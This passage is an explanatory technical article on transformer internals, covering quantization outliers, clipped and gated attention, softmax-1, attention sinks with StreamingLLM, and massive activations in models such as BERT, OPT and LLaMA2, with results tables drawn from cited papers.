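But the figure of 1,294 overstates how badly BERT tolerates quantization. It varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,046, and depended on how the team set the range for the weights. With 6-bit weights and a range chosen to minimize the squared rounding error, the ordinary model's perplexity was only 6.49, compared with 4.56 for clipped softmax. Bondarenko and colleagues attribute the lower perplexity to the narrower weight range, which also reduced the activations.

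### Mixed results on OPT and the vision transformer

They also trained a 125-million-parameter OPT model and the vision transformer from scratch. In some OPT runs they applied weight decay to the LayerNorm gains, which the standard recipe doesn't do, and in some vision runs they added a LayerNorm right after the step that turns patches into vectors. The paper's main comparison is between modified models with these extra changes and ordinary models without them, so the appendix gives a fairer comparison. The OPT scores below are perplexities, where lower is better, and the vision scores are accuracies in percent.

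| Model | Attention | Full precision | Largest activation | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Ordinary | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| OPT-125M | Gated | 15.50 | 36 | 16.25 |
| OPT-125M, gain decay | Ordinary | 15.96 | 88 | 39.46 |
| OPT-125M, gain decay | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63 | 37.20 |
| OPT-125M, gain decay | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |
| Vision transformer | Ordinary | 80.75 | 359 | 69.24 |
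| Vision transformer | Clipped softmax | 80.24 | 69 | 78.71 |
| Vision transformer | Gated | 80.62 | 86 | 79.16 |
| Vision transformer, extra LayerNorm | Ordinary | 80.98 | 81 | 79.62 |
| Vision transformer, extra LayerNorm | Clipped softmax | 80.89 | 74 | 79.77 |
| Vision transformer, extra LayerNorm | Gated | 81.01 | 80 | 79.82 |

Gated attention worked on OPT with and without gain decay, but clipped softmax failed. Its 8-bit perplexity was 37.20, far worse than the ordinary model's 21.18, though about the same as the ordinary model's with gain decay. Kurtosis, measured here on the attention layers' outputs, rose to about 19,700, compared with about 2,100 for the matched ordinary model.

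Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for this. The reason may be that a fixed cutoff doesn't suit a model that processes text from left to right. The tenth token can attend to only ten tokens, so evenly spread attention gives each of them 0.1, well above OPT's cutoff of about 0.023. Only early tokens would therefore still need a sink. BERT doesn't have this problem because every token can attend to the whole passage.

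In the vision transformer, the extra LayerNorm alone raised 8-bit accuracy from 69.24 to 79.62 percent, and adding the new attention mechanisms then raised it by at most 0.2 points. Without the LayerNorm, the new mechanisms raised accuracy by 9 to 10 points. Distinct outliers were present right after the patches became vectors, before any attention layer or feed-forward block. The four-step hypothesis does not explain these outliers, so at least some of the vision model's large values had another cause.

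Gated attention was less successful in larger OPT models. At 350 million parameters, quantization raised the gated model's perplexity from 13.01 to 14.42 and the ordinary model's from 13.19 to 37.52. At 1.3 billion, it raised the gated model's perplexity from 12.21 to 29.95 and the ordinary model's from 12.13 to 989.6. The gate greatly reduced the outliers, but the larger gated model's largest activation was still 67. Simple 8-bit rounding increased that model's perplexity nearly two and a half times, which made it unusable.

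Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried adding gates to an already trained OPT-1.3B. They doubled each gate's output so that it started at about 1, which left the model almost unchanged at first. After 4,000 steps of training, the largest activation was 50.9, compared with 79.3 after the same amount of ordinary training, and perplexity was slightly better. The gates may not account for all of the improvement, because the team also added a small penalty on large feed-forward outputs to suppress the existing outliers. They reported no 8-bit results for this model.

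### What retraining adds to the correlation

Ordinary softmax attention is part of the cause of the outliers in these BERT models. The models shared their data and optimizer, and changing how attention turns scores into an output shrank the outliers by a factor of more than 30. Attention therefore doesn't merely follow the outliers. The overlap between the two couldn't establish this, because heads might attend to separators whose values are already large for some unrelated reason, such as the tokens' frequency. The null result for ζ also makes it less likely that any small disturbance to the softmax would have shrunk the outliers.

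Retraining doesn't confirm every step of the hypothesis. Clipping changes both the forward computation and the gradients, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the score gap in step 2 from that of the persistent gradient in step 4. Gating leaves the softmax unchanged and still reduced the outliers, which suggests that exact zeros are not essential as long as the model has an easy way to make an update small.

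He and colleagues repeated the OPT-125M experiment and found that gating's success depended on the training recipe. With the original settings, the ordinary model had an 8-bit perplexity of 63.4 and the gated model 16.2. These are the results for the gated model as they changed one setting after another:

| Training of the gated model | Kurtosis | Perplexity | 8-bit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
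| Original settings | 4.5 | 15.63 | 16.2 |
| No dropout | 28.8 | 15.08 | 18.7 |
| And a higher learning rate | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 |
| And a larger ε in AdamW | 16.0 | 14.78 | 15.54 |
| SOAP instead, with the usual ε | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 |

The outliers partly returned when the model had gates but no dropout. But switching to SOAP had largely removed them from the model with ordinary, ungated attention. That model presumably still needed no-ops, so needing them doesn't inevitably produce outlier dimensions.

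The no-op hypothesis also does not easily explain the columns described in *LLM.int8()*, which are large at three quarters of all positions. It explains extreme values at a few tokens much better, because adding the same amount to every token's attention score does not change the softmax output.

### Attention Is Off By One

In July 2023 the programmer Evan Miller published a blog post, *Attention Is Off By One*, that blamed the outliers on attention and proposed a simpler fix. In their 2023 paper on attention sinks, Xiao and colleagues describe the proposal as a response to findings on quantization outliers, including those from Qualcomm. Miller added a 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

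softmax-1 weight = exp(sⱼ) / ( 1 + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ) )

The weights now sum to less than one and can all be close to zero. Three scores of −100 give weights of almost zero, instead of a third each. When a token matches well, the added 1 has little effect. For scores of 4, 0 and 0, it lowers every weight by less than 2 percent. Adding the 1 is equivalent to adding an imaginary token whose key and value are all zeros, so its score is always 0 and it contributes nothing to the output.

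Softmax-1 can also be understood as a gate. If Z is the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all real tokens, then

softmax-1 weight = ordinary weight · Z / (1 + Z)

The factor Z / (1 + Z) scales every token's weight equally, so the head's output shrinks but the tokens' relative weights stay the same. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) makes the same point and adds that the change doesn't require attention to concentrate on any token. Unlike the Qualcomm gate, this factor adds no parameters, because it depends only on the attention scores.

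The total weight on 128 equally scored tokens falls to 1 percent when each score is about −9.4. The distance is the same as before, but it is measured from a fixed zero rather than from another token's score. No real token has to stand out, so none needs an extreme hidden state.

Xiao and colleagues tested the idea's effect on attention rather than on outliers. They trained 160-million-parameter models and measured perplexity when the models could no longer attend to the beginning of a long text. With softmax-1, perplexity was 29,214 without the first tokens and 18.01 with four of them restored. The model evidently still used real tokens as sinks, even though softmax-1 gave it an imaginary one.

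Kaul and colleagues got a clearer effect on attention in their 130-million-parameter GPT-2. With the ordinary softmax, the first token received 46 percent of all attention and was the most attended token in 53 percent of cases, counting each combination of head and query separately. With softmax-1 these figures fell to 4 and 2 percent, and the model predicted text just as well. The largest activations, averaged over layers, changed much more at the first token than elsewhere:

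| Model | First token, softmax | First token, softmax-1 | Other tokens, softmax | Other tokens, softmax-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 60M | 1,856 | 305 | 267 | 259 |
| GPT-2, 130M | 7,018 | 1,134 | 1,015 | 968 |
| Llama 2, 130M | 4,623 | 1,340 | 1,627 | 1,230 |

Kaul and colleagues disagree with Miller's explanation because outliers remained after first-token attention had almost disappeared. But their figures support a narrower version of it. Softmax-1 cut the largest first-token values by 71 to 84 percent, to roughly the level of the other tokens, while the largest values at other tokens in GPT-2 barely changed. Attention therefore seems to cause most of the excess at the first token, but not the large values that all tokens share.

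Those shared values might be useful under softmax-1. A constant added to every score no longer cancels out, so a dimension with the same large value at every token could lower all of a head's scores together and switch the head off. This would fit with the columns persisting, but it needs testing. One could test this by giving each head a learned offset for its scores and checking whether the columns shrink.

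There is also little evidence on how softmax-1 alone affects quantization. Kaul and colleagues quantized only models with both softmax-1 and OrthoAdam or with neither, so the improvement in 8-bit perplexity can't be credited to softmax-1 by itself.

Like clipped softmax, other replacements for the softmax allow attention weights of exactly zero. *Softpick* (2025) introduces one whose weights also need not sum to one. It eliminated attention sinks by the paper's measure and greatly reduced kurtosis in models with 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that such functions can make low-bit quantization work without loss of accuracy, but that some spread attention too evenly for tasks that depend on a few particular tokens. These functions also require retraining and may not work with the optimized software that makes ordinary attention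 fast.

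## Attention sinks, found when long conversations broke the model

Guangxuan Xiao, who led the work on SmoothQuant, discovered attention sinks while working on a different problem. Xiao's retrospective, *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* (MIT HAN Lab, 2025), describes a summer internship at Meta in 2023, where the task was to make a chatbot handle conversations longer than its training texts. Deleting the oldest tokens from memory made the model produce nonsense once the first few were gone. Keeping those few and deleting the oldest of the rest solved the problem.

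In a paper that year, Xiao and colleagues introduced both the StreamingLLM method and the term "attention sink". Xiao took the name from graph theory, where a sink is a node with incoming edges but no outgoing ones.

### A cache that keeps only recent tokens

Each time a model adds a token to a text, it needs the keys and values of the earlier tokens. These don't change, because no token can attend to later ones, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, with keys and values of 128 numbers each. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes up

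2 · 32 · 32 · 128 · 2 = 524,288 bytes

or half a megabyte. In their conference slides, Xiao and colleagues calculate that four conversations of 32,000 tokens would need 64 gigabytes, several times as much as the model's weights.

Long texts also make the predictions worse. LLaMA2 models were trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. When the 13-billion-parameter version processed a book of 65,000 tokens with a full cache, its perplexity was 5,641.

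Window attention, which keeps only the most recent tokens in the cache, should solve both problems. Memory use stops growing, and no token is farther away than the model is used to. The model loses the older text, but the last thousand tokens usually contain most of what it needs to predict the next one. Perplexity should therefore rise only a little, but the actual results for LLaMA2-13B were very different:

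| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks replacing the first 4, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

The collapse began as soon as the cache was full and the first token dropped out.

### Why losing one token changes every weight

Xiao and colleagues plotted the attention of LLaMA2-7B and found that its heads attended heavily to the first token in the layers above the bottom two. In texts of 4,096 tokens, the first token often received more than half of the last token's attention, averaged over the heads in a layer.

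The first token's score therefore supplies much of the softmax denominator. Deleting the token removes exp(s₁) from that sum, and every other weight grows by the same factor:

new weight = aⱼ / (1 − a₁)

Deleting the first token doubles the other attention weights if it had half the attention, and multiplies them by fifty if it had 98 percent. In the earlier example of a no-op, the remaining 2 percent went to a word with a value vector of length 5, so deleting the sink would raise the length of the head's output from at most 0.2 to 5. A head that had added almost nothing to the hidden state would then add a large vector, and this can happen in many heads at once.

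This example assumes that the sink has a small value vector, as the separator did in BERT. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this for LLaMA3-8B, where the first token's value vectors were much shorter than the average for other tokens.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Infinite*, independently found that a model needs its starting tokens but explained it differently. In LLaMA2, the hidden states of roughly the first 25 tokens lay far from those of later tokens. Han and colleagues argued that deleting the starting tokens keeps a head's output away from the region occupied by those tokens' value vectors. But if those vectors are as short as they are in LLaMA3-8B, they contribute little to the output, so the change in the softmax denominator probably matters more.

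The damage varied widely between models. Xiao and colleagues restored different numbers of initial tokens while keeping the total cache size fixed:

| Model | No initial tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

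Falcon and Pythia got worse without collapsing. The rule that a model needs four initial tokens comes from LLaMA2-7B, since one was enough for the other three models. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models use several tokens as attention sinks because their training texts had no consistent first token. LLaMA2's developers added a start marker, but they cut the text into chunks afterwards, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token. The lack of a consistent first token can't be the whole explanation, because Xiao and colleagues say the other models had none either.

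### Does position or meaning make a token a sink?

To test whether the first words of a book matter because they set the topic or style, Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, almost as low as with the original words. They concluded that the tokens' absolute position matters more than their meaning.

Xiao and colleagues ran the line-break test on LLaMA2-13B, where massive activations occur only at the first token, whatever it is, so the choice of line breaks doesn't undermine the result. In LLaMA2-7B, Mingjie Sun and colleagues later found massive activations at the first token and also at the first period or line break, so a line break might have been a good sink in that model wherever it stood.

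The oldest token in the cache does not automatically act as a sink. In window attention, its key and value were computed when it was in the middle of the text. A slower method, sliding-window recomputation, processes the last few hundred or thousand tokens from scratch for every new token. It also discards the start of the text, but its perplexity stays low, probably because the oldest token in each window has nothing before it when the model processes it, so it can become a new sink.

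"Absolute position" is also somewhat misleading, because models develop sinks even without position encoding. Gu and colleagues measured the sink ratio, the share of heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of the attention on average. In small models they trained, the ratio was 18 percent with Llama's position encoding and 20 percent with none. Kaul and colleagues found that the first token still dominated in a GPT-2-style model without position encoding, though less strongly.

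A model can also recognize the first token because it is the only token that can attend only to itself. Gu and colleagues' tests with unusual inputs support this. In LLaMA3-8B, the sink ratio was 99 percent on ordinary text and 91 percent on random tokens, but zero on a single repeated token. LLaMA3 encodes only the distances between tokens, so each copy averages identical value vectors and ends up with the same hidden state as the first. All the copies then have massive activations, and attention spreads among them. GPT2-XL adds a learned vector for each position, so it can tell the copies apart, and its sink ratio on repeated tokens was still 62 percent.

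Training can also move the sink. When Gu and colleagues put the same token in second or third place in every training text, that token became the sink instead of the first token. Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens attend to one another in both directions, and the fifth token became dominant. The sink is usually the first token, but a model can learn to use another if it can reliably identify that token and almost every other token can attend to it.

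### How StreamingLLM works

StreamingLLM permanently keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens, along with those of a window of the most recent tokens. When a new token arrives and the cache is full, StreamingLLM deletes the keys and values of the oldest token in the window. The model needs no further training.

StreamingLLM also renumbers the tokens. Suppose the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, and the model is processing token 9. StreamingLLM gives these eight tokens positions 0 to 7, closing the gap left by tokens 4 and 5. Without renumbering, the distance to the first token would keep growing, and after a million tokens it would be far beyond any distance seen in training. *LM-Infinite* avoids this by capping the distance at the maximum from training.

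The renumbering works only with encodings based on the distance between tokens. Llama models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so StreamingLLM stores each key before rotation and, at every step, rotates it according to its current position in the cache. MPT instead lowers each attention score by an amount that grows with distance, which StreamingLLM calculates from the cache positions.

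Xiao and colleagues ran ten models from the LLaMA2, Falcon, Pythia and MPT families on 100 books joined into one text. Perplexity stayed stable for more than 4 million tokens. They also gave LLaMA2 chat models a continuous stream of science questions. The 70-billion-parameter model answered 91.29 percent of the easier set correctly when it received the questions one at a time. On the continuous stream, it answered 91.37 percent correctly with StreamingLLM and 0.12 percent with window attention.

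The paper reports a speedup of up to 22.2 times over sliding-window recomputation. MIT News' *A new way to let AI chatbots converse all day without crashing* gives times for two cache sizes. With a cache of 4,096 tokens, recomputation took 1,411 milliseconds per new token and StreamingLLM took 65. With 256 tokens, the times were 63 and 31 milliseconds, a twofold difference. Window attention would be about as fast as StreamingLLM, but it fails once the text is longer than the cache. The article also states that tokens keep their original position numbers, which is the opposite of what the paper describes.

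### Deleted text is still gone

A model can process 4 million tokens without remembering them, a point Xiao and colleagues put on a slide as "Non-stop chatting ≠ Infinite context". A model can predict most words in a book from the preceding page or two, so stable perplexity is weak evidence of long-term memory.

They tested this by asking a version of LLaMA2-7B adapted for long texts about information from earlier lines, each 23 tokens long:

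| Distance to the answer | Cache of 2,048 tokens | Cache of 4,096 | Cache of 8,192 | Cache of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 tokens | 85.80% | 84.60% | 81.15% | 77.65% |
| 1,840 tokens | 75.30% | 77.15% | 76.40% | 73.80% |
| 2,300 tokens | 0% | 61.60% | 50.10% | 40.50% |
| 4,600 tokens | 0% | 0% | 62.75% | 46.90% |
| 18,400 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy fell to zero once the answer was no longer in the cache. On many answers, the model also did worse with the largest cache than with a smaller one, even though both contained the answer, so keeping a token doesn't guarantee that the model can use it well.

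The same limit affects questions about long documents. On a test about stories, LLaMA2-7B's chat version scored 18.7 when it received only the first and last 1,750 tokens of the text. StreamingLLM scored 11.6 when it kept four initial tokens and 3,496 recent ones, but 18.2 when it kept 1,750 from each end instead. The four initial tokens stabilize attention, but they can't replace the instructions and facts at the start of a document.

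### Training a model with its own sink

If models use the first tokens as attention sinks because nothing better is available, a dedicated token should replace them. To test this, Xiao and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models from scratch. One used the ordinary softmax, and another, called the zero sink, used softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator. A third had a learnable sink token at the start of every training text, and a fourth, reported in an appendix, had two. The table gives perplexity with different numbers of initial tokens in a cache of 1,024, counting the learnable tokens as initial ones.

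| Model | No initial tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Zero sink | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| One learnable sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |
| Two learnable sink tokens | 1,262 | 25.73 | 18.05 | 18.05 |

The model with one learnable token needed only that token, and its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was about the same as the accuracy of the model without a learnable token. The model with two learnable tokens needed both, which suggests that models come to depend on whatever constant tokens their training provides.

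The zero sink was less successful. The figures hardly support Xiao and colleagues' claim that it eased the problem to some extent. Its perplexity was slightly higher than the ordinary model's when one or two initial tokens were kept, and about a thousand times higher when none were. Softmax-1 doesn't require the attention weights to sum to one, so that requirement can't be the only reason the model depended on the first tokens.

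One possible reason is that the zero sink has the same score, 0, for every query, so a head can use it only by pushing the scores of all the real tokens well below zero. A learnable token has an ordinary key, so its score can vary with the query. Gu and colleagues removed the first-token sink from their small models by adding a learned key with an all-zero value vector, so the zero value is probably not what limits the zero sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learned sink score for each head, the same for every query, in a pilot model with 10 billion parameters, and the first token remained a sink in several heads.

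But softmax-1 almost eliminated first-token dominance in Kaul and colleagues' GPT-2-style model. They measured how much attention the first token received, while Xiao and colleagues measured what happened when it was removed. A few heads that still rely on the first token could make its removal very damaging without raising its average share of attention much. The perplexities in the table also come from a single book and one training run per model, so small differences between them may not mean much.

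### From an internship project to released models

According to the retrospective, Intel added StreamingLLM to its software for running transformers in October 2023, and Hugging Face followed in December. That month, researchers used it to run a model on an iPhone with no limit on output length. Nvidia added it to its TensorRT-LLM software in January 2024.

The retrospective appeared in the same week as OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which have a learned sink score in every head. According to the retrospective, OpenAI explicitly attributes this design to StreamingLLM, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) only describes the mechanism as "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks" and cites both.

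The retrospective also speculates that the built-in sinks help these models work with 4-bit weights. That is possible, but OpenAI also trained the models further with the weights in that format, which alone could explain the models' accuracy.

### The connection with quantization

The retrospective names earlier work on BERT and vision transformers as precedents and treats quantization mainly as a later application. The original paper connects attention sinks to quantization research more directly. Xiao and colleagues explain that the softmax forces heads to put unneeded attention somewhere, then write that research on quantization outliers had made a similar observation, citing SmoothQuant and the 2023 paper by Bondarenko and colleagues.

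In the same year, two groups had blamed the same property of the softmax for seemingly unrelated problems, one after studying rounding errors and the other after deleting old tokens. Bondarenko and colleagues had found extreme activations at the tokens where BERT's heads put their unneeded attention. Xiao and colleagues found heavy attention to the first token in much larger models. They reported only attention patterns and model performance and didn't measure the hidden states, so their paper couldn't show whether a language model's sinks and its largest activations occur at the same tokens.

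## Massive activations as constant bias terms

In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues examined the hidden states of language models directly. In the models whose attention they plotted, the tokens that received most of the attention also had the largest activations. They called these values massive activations and argued that a model uses them as biases, constants that it adds regardless of the input, like the b in y = Wx + b.

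### Four values among 40,000

For a short input such as "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the hidden states in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B have about 40,000 entries, of which at most four are massive. The largest is about 2,000, roughly 10,000 times the median of 0.2. The massive entries occur in feature dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. A text with neither a period nor a line break has only two.

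Other models have similar values in different places:

| Model | Two largest values | Dimensions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 1415 and 2533 | First token, first period or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 2100 and 4743 | First token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 2070 and 3398 | First token, punctuation, some words such as "and" and "of" |

GPT-2 and MPT follow the pattern of LLaMA2-13B, while LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 follow that of Mixtral. The gap between massive and ordinary values can be clear, as in LLaMA2-13B, where the third-largest value is only 51.

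The team ran 100 texts of 4,096 tokens through each model to find where massive activations arise. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in the output of layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32. In LLaMA2-13B, they appear in layer 4. One layer produces them at nearly full size, and residual addition carries them forward until the last layers remove them.

### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

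Massive activations hardly vary between texts. Over the 100 texts, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and in LLaMA2-13B the figures were −1,277.5 and 14.6. An ordinary activation varies by more than its average size.

Mingjie Sun and colleagues then changed the values once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. The accuracy in this table is an average over five question-answering and reasoning tasks, and the perplexity is on WikiText:

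| Massive activations | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing at most four massive activations destroyed the 7B model's performance. As a control, zeroing the same number of activations of about median size did no harm. This control has the same weakness as the random-dimension control in *LLM.int8()*, because the median-sized activations are only about 0.2 and zeroing them barely changes them.

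Setting the values to their mean is the more informative test because it keeps their size but removes any information about the particular text. If the exact values encoded the topic or language, for example, the replacement would raise perplexity. Perplexity did not rise, so the model needs large values there, but they can be the same for every input, like a bias term.

However, a standard deviation of 141 is only about 5.5 percent of 2,557, so the replacement was usually a small change. The test shows that the remaining variation is unimportant, but it doesn't show that the model would still work with a different constant.

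### How the constant reaches other tokens

Values at the first token can affect other tokens only through attention, and the normalization before each attention block largely determines what attention receives. For example, a first token with values of 2,557 and −1,507 in two of its 4,096 dimensions has a root mean square of about 46. Before the learned gains are applied, RMSNorm therefore scales those two values to about 55 and −32 and an ordinary value of 0.5 to about 0.01, which leaves almost nothing of the original word in the vector.

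The normalized vectors of the first token and the first period therefore look nearly identical, and so do the keys and values that the heads compute from them. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on these two tokens from layer 3 on, right after the massive activations appear. Most other tokens get negative attention scores, while these two get slightly positive ones, which is enough to give them most of the weight after the softmax.

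If C is the set of tokens with massive activations, a head's output splits into two parts:

output = Σ (j in C) aⱼvⱼ + Σ (j not in C) aⱼvⱼ

In layers 3, 15 and 30 of LLaMA2-7B, Mingjie Sun and colleagues plotted the part of the attention output that comes from the first token and the first period. Within each layer, it was nearly the same for every later token and across different sentences. Attention to these two tokens therefore acts like a bias term, adding roughly the same vector to every later token, although no parameter in the model is labeled as a bias.

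A constant update is not quite a no-op, because a no-op adds nothing. The two descriptions agree if the constant is small, as it would be in LLaMA3-8B, where the first token's value vectors have small norms. But in the bias account the constant itself is useful to the model, whereas in the no-op account the main benefit is that the head has somewhere to put its attention.

### Giving each head its own key and value

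If models create massive activations to obtain a bias, supplying one directly should make them unnecessary. The team added a learned key k′ and a learned value v′ to every head. With s′ = q · k′ / √d_k as the extra score, the head computes

output = ( exp(s₁)v₁ + … + exp(sₙ)vₙ + exp(s′)v′ ) / ( exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ) + exp(s′) )

This explicit attention bias works like an extra token that exists only inside each attention head. It adds just 18,432 parameters to a GPT-2 with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 64 numbers per vector.

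They trained three small GPT-2 models on about 2 billion tokens each. One was standard, one had a learnable sink token at the start of every text, as Xiao and colleagues had proposed, and one had the explicit bias. All three reached a validation score of 3.04. The paper labels this score perplexity, but for models this small it is almost certainly the loss, which would make the perplexity about 21.

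Massive activations disappeared only in the model with the explicit bias, where most of the attention went to k′ even in the first layer. The sink token didn't remove them, probably because it is an input token with its own embedding. Every layer still has to compute its key and value from its hidden state, so an extreme hidden state is still useful. With the explicit bias, each head learns k′ and the matching value directly.

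The failed experiments help distinguish the two accounts. Neither fixing k′ and v′ at zero (equivalent to softmax-1) nor adding a learned constant v′ to the output of ordinary attention eliminated massive activations. The first result is compatible with the GPT-2 results of Kaul and colleagues, where softmax-1 shrank the largest first-token values but left them well above 100.

This last result counts against the simplest version of the bias account, because a model that only needed to add a constant could have used v′. A learned key that can absorb attention seems to matter more. This is consistent with Gu and colleagues' finding that a learned key with an all-zero value was enough to remove the first-token sink in their small models. But Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested every variant only on a small GPT-2, and said that larger models remained to be tried.

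### Are these the outlier features of 2022?

Three studies that people often cite together measured different things:

| Study | Where it measured | What counted as large | Where the large values were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dettmers and colleagues, 2022 | Inputs to the attention and feed-forward matrices | 6 or more, in enough layers and positions | A few dimensions, at most tokens in large models |
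| Bondarenko and colleagues, 2023 | BERT's feed-forward outputs in layers 10 and 11 | More than six standard deviations from the mean | Seven dimensions, over 97 percent at separators and punctuation |
| Mingjie Sun and colleagues, 2024 | Hidden states after residual addition | Over 100 and about 1,000 times the median | Very few dimensions, at very few tokens |

Massive activations and outlier features are different objects, at least in LLaMA2. None of the 10 outlier features in the 7B model or the 25 in the 13B model shared a dimension with a massive activation. In a text of 4,096 tokens, an outlier feature needs large values at about 246 positions, so a massive activation at one or two tokens isn't enough. A dimension with a massive activation could still qualify if it were also above 6 at hundreds of other tokens, but dimension 1415 wasn't.

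The comparison is imperfect because Dettmers and colleagues measured activations after normalization, while the 2024 study generally used the hidden state before it, where a threshold of 6 means something different. It also covers only two models, both from one family. The image model MAE ViT-L is a clear case of a model with an outlier feature but no massive activations. Its dimension 927 is large at every token.

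The outliers that Bondarenko and colleagues found in BERT look much more like massive activations than outlier features, so their no-op hypothesis is more relevant to massive activations.

The outlier dimensions in *BERT Busters* are harder to classify, because Kovaleva and colleagues identified them from the normalization weights. Outlier dimensions identified this way can also have massive activations. Mingjie Sun and colleagues note that Zhao and colleagues had found an outlier weight in LLaMA2-13B's normalization layers at dimension 2100, one of the two dimensions with massive activations, and that zeroing that weight badly damaged the model.

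Researchers still confuse these objects. For example, Chen and colleagues describe the 2022 definition as a six-standard-deviation threshold, but that is the one Bondarenko and colleagues used for BERT.

### Which claims hold in other models

The interventions of 2024 covered two language models. A year later, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated them on a much wider range, this time with the start marker that many models expect. These are some of their perplexities on WikiText:

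| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

The claim that massive activations are constants is well supported, because setting them to their mean was almost harmless in every model that had them. But they are not indispensable in every model. Zeroing them changed the perplexity of GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B by less than 1 percent, and OLMo-2-7B had none.

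Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would fail when their massive activations were zeroed. In the most vulnerable models, these activations tended to jump in the first few layers, stay level, and drop at the end. In Falcon-2-11B, which lost little performance, they grow in several steps. Some models may have been unharmed because the team zeroed the activations only where they first appeared, so later layers that add to them could rebuild much of what was lost. Zeroing them after every layer would settle whether this explanation is right.

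The rule about which tokens have massive activations also has exceptions. In Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models, they appeared at words with clear meanings, such as "polished", "mass" and "cold". In Gemma-7B and the Gemma-2 models, they appeared only when the text began with a start marker.

The explicit attention bias is the claim that generalized worst. It again reduced massive activations in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, now trained on 50 billion tokens, but the model scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, throughout training. The team also trained LLaMA-style models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens:

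| Change to the 1B model | Largest activation | Median | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Explicit attention bias | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| Dynamic Tanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| Target Variance Rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Explicit bias and rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |

Dynamic Tanh replaces the normalization layers with a function that squashes large values, and Target Variance Rescaling keeps the spread of the weights near a set level during training. The explicit bias alone did not reduce the largest activation. With that bias, attention went to the extra key in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the start marker, so giving every head a bias doesn't ensure that the heads use it.

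By the 2024 definition, the last model in the table has no massive activations, while the one with rescaling alone still does. The ratio of the largest value to the median dropped from about 1,200 to about 230, mostly because the median more than tripled. The largest value fell by only a third, from 235 to 158. Attention still concentrated on one or two tokens in all of these models, even where the largest activation was only 47.

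Massive activations remain common in newer models. Chen and colleagues found that 20 of the 24 models in their main comparison met the definition. Three of the four exceptions were Qwen3.5 models, whose activations are all fairly small. The fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, peaked at 7,968, but this was only about 570 times the median of 13.9 at that token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached 43,008 despite its learned sink scores, which suggests that giving heads another place to put their attention does not always prevent massive activations.

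Another possibility is that these values arise because the hidden state serves too many functions at once. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests this by giving models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected part of the hidden state for the output. The protected part developed the same kind of outlier at the start token, and pressure to keep that part sparse made the outlier stronger.

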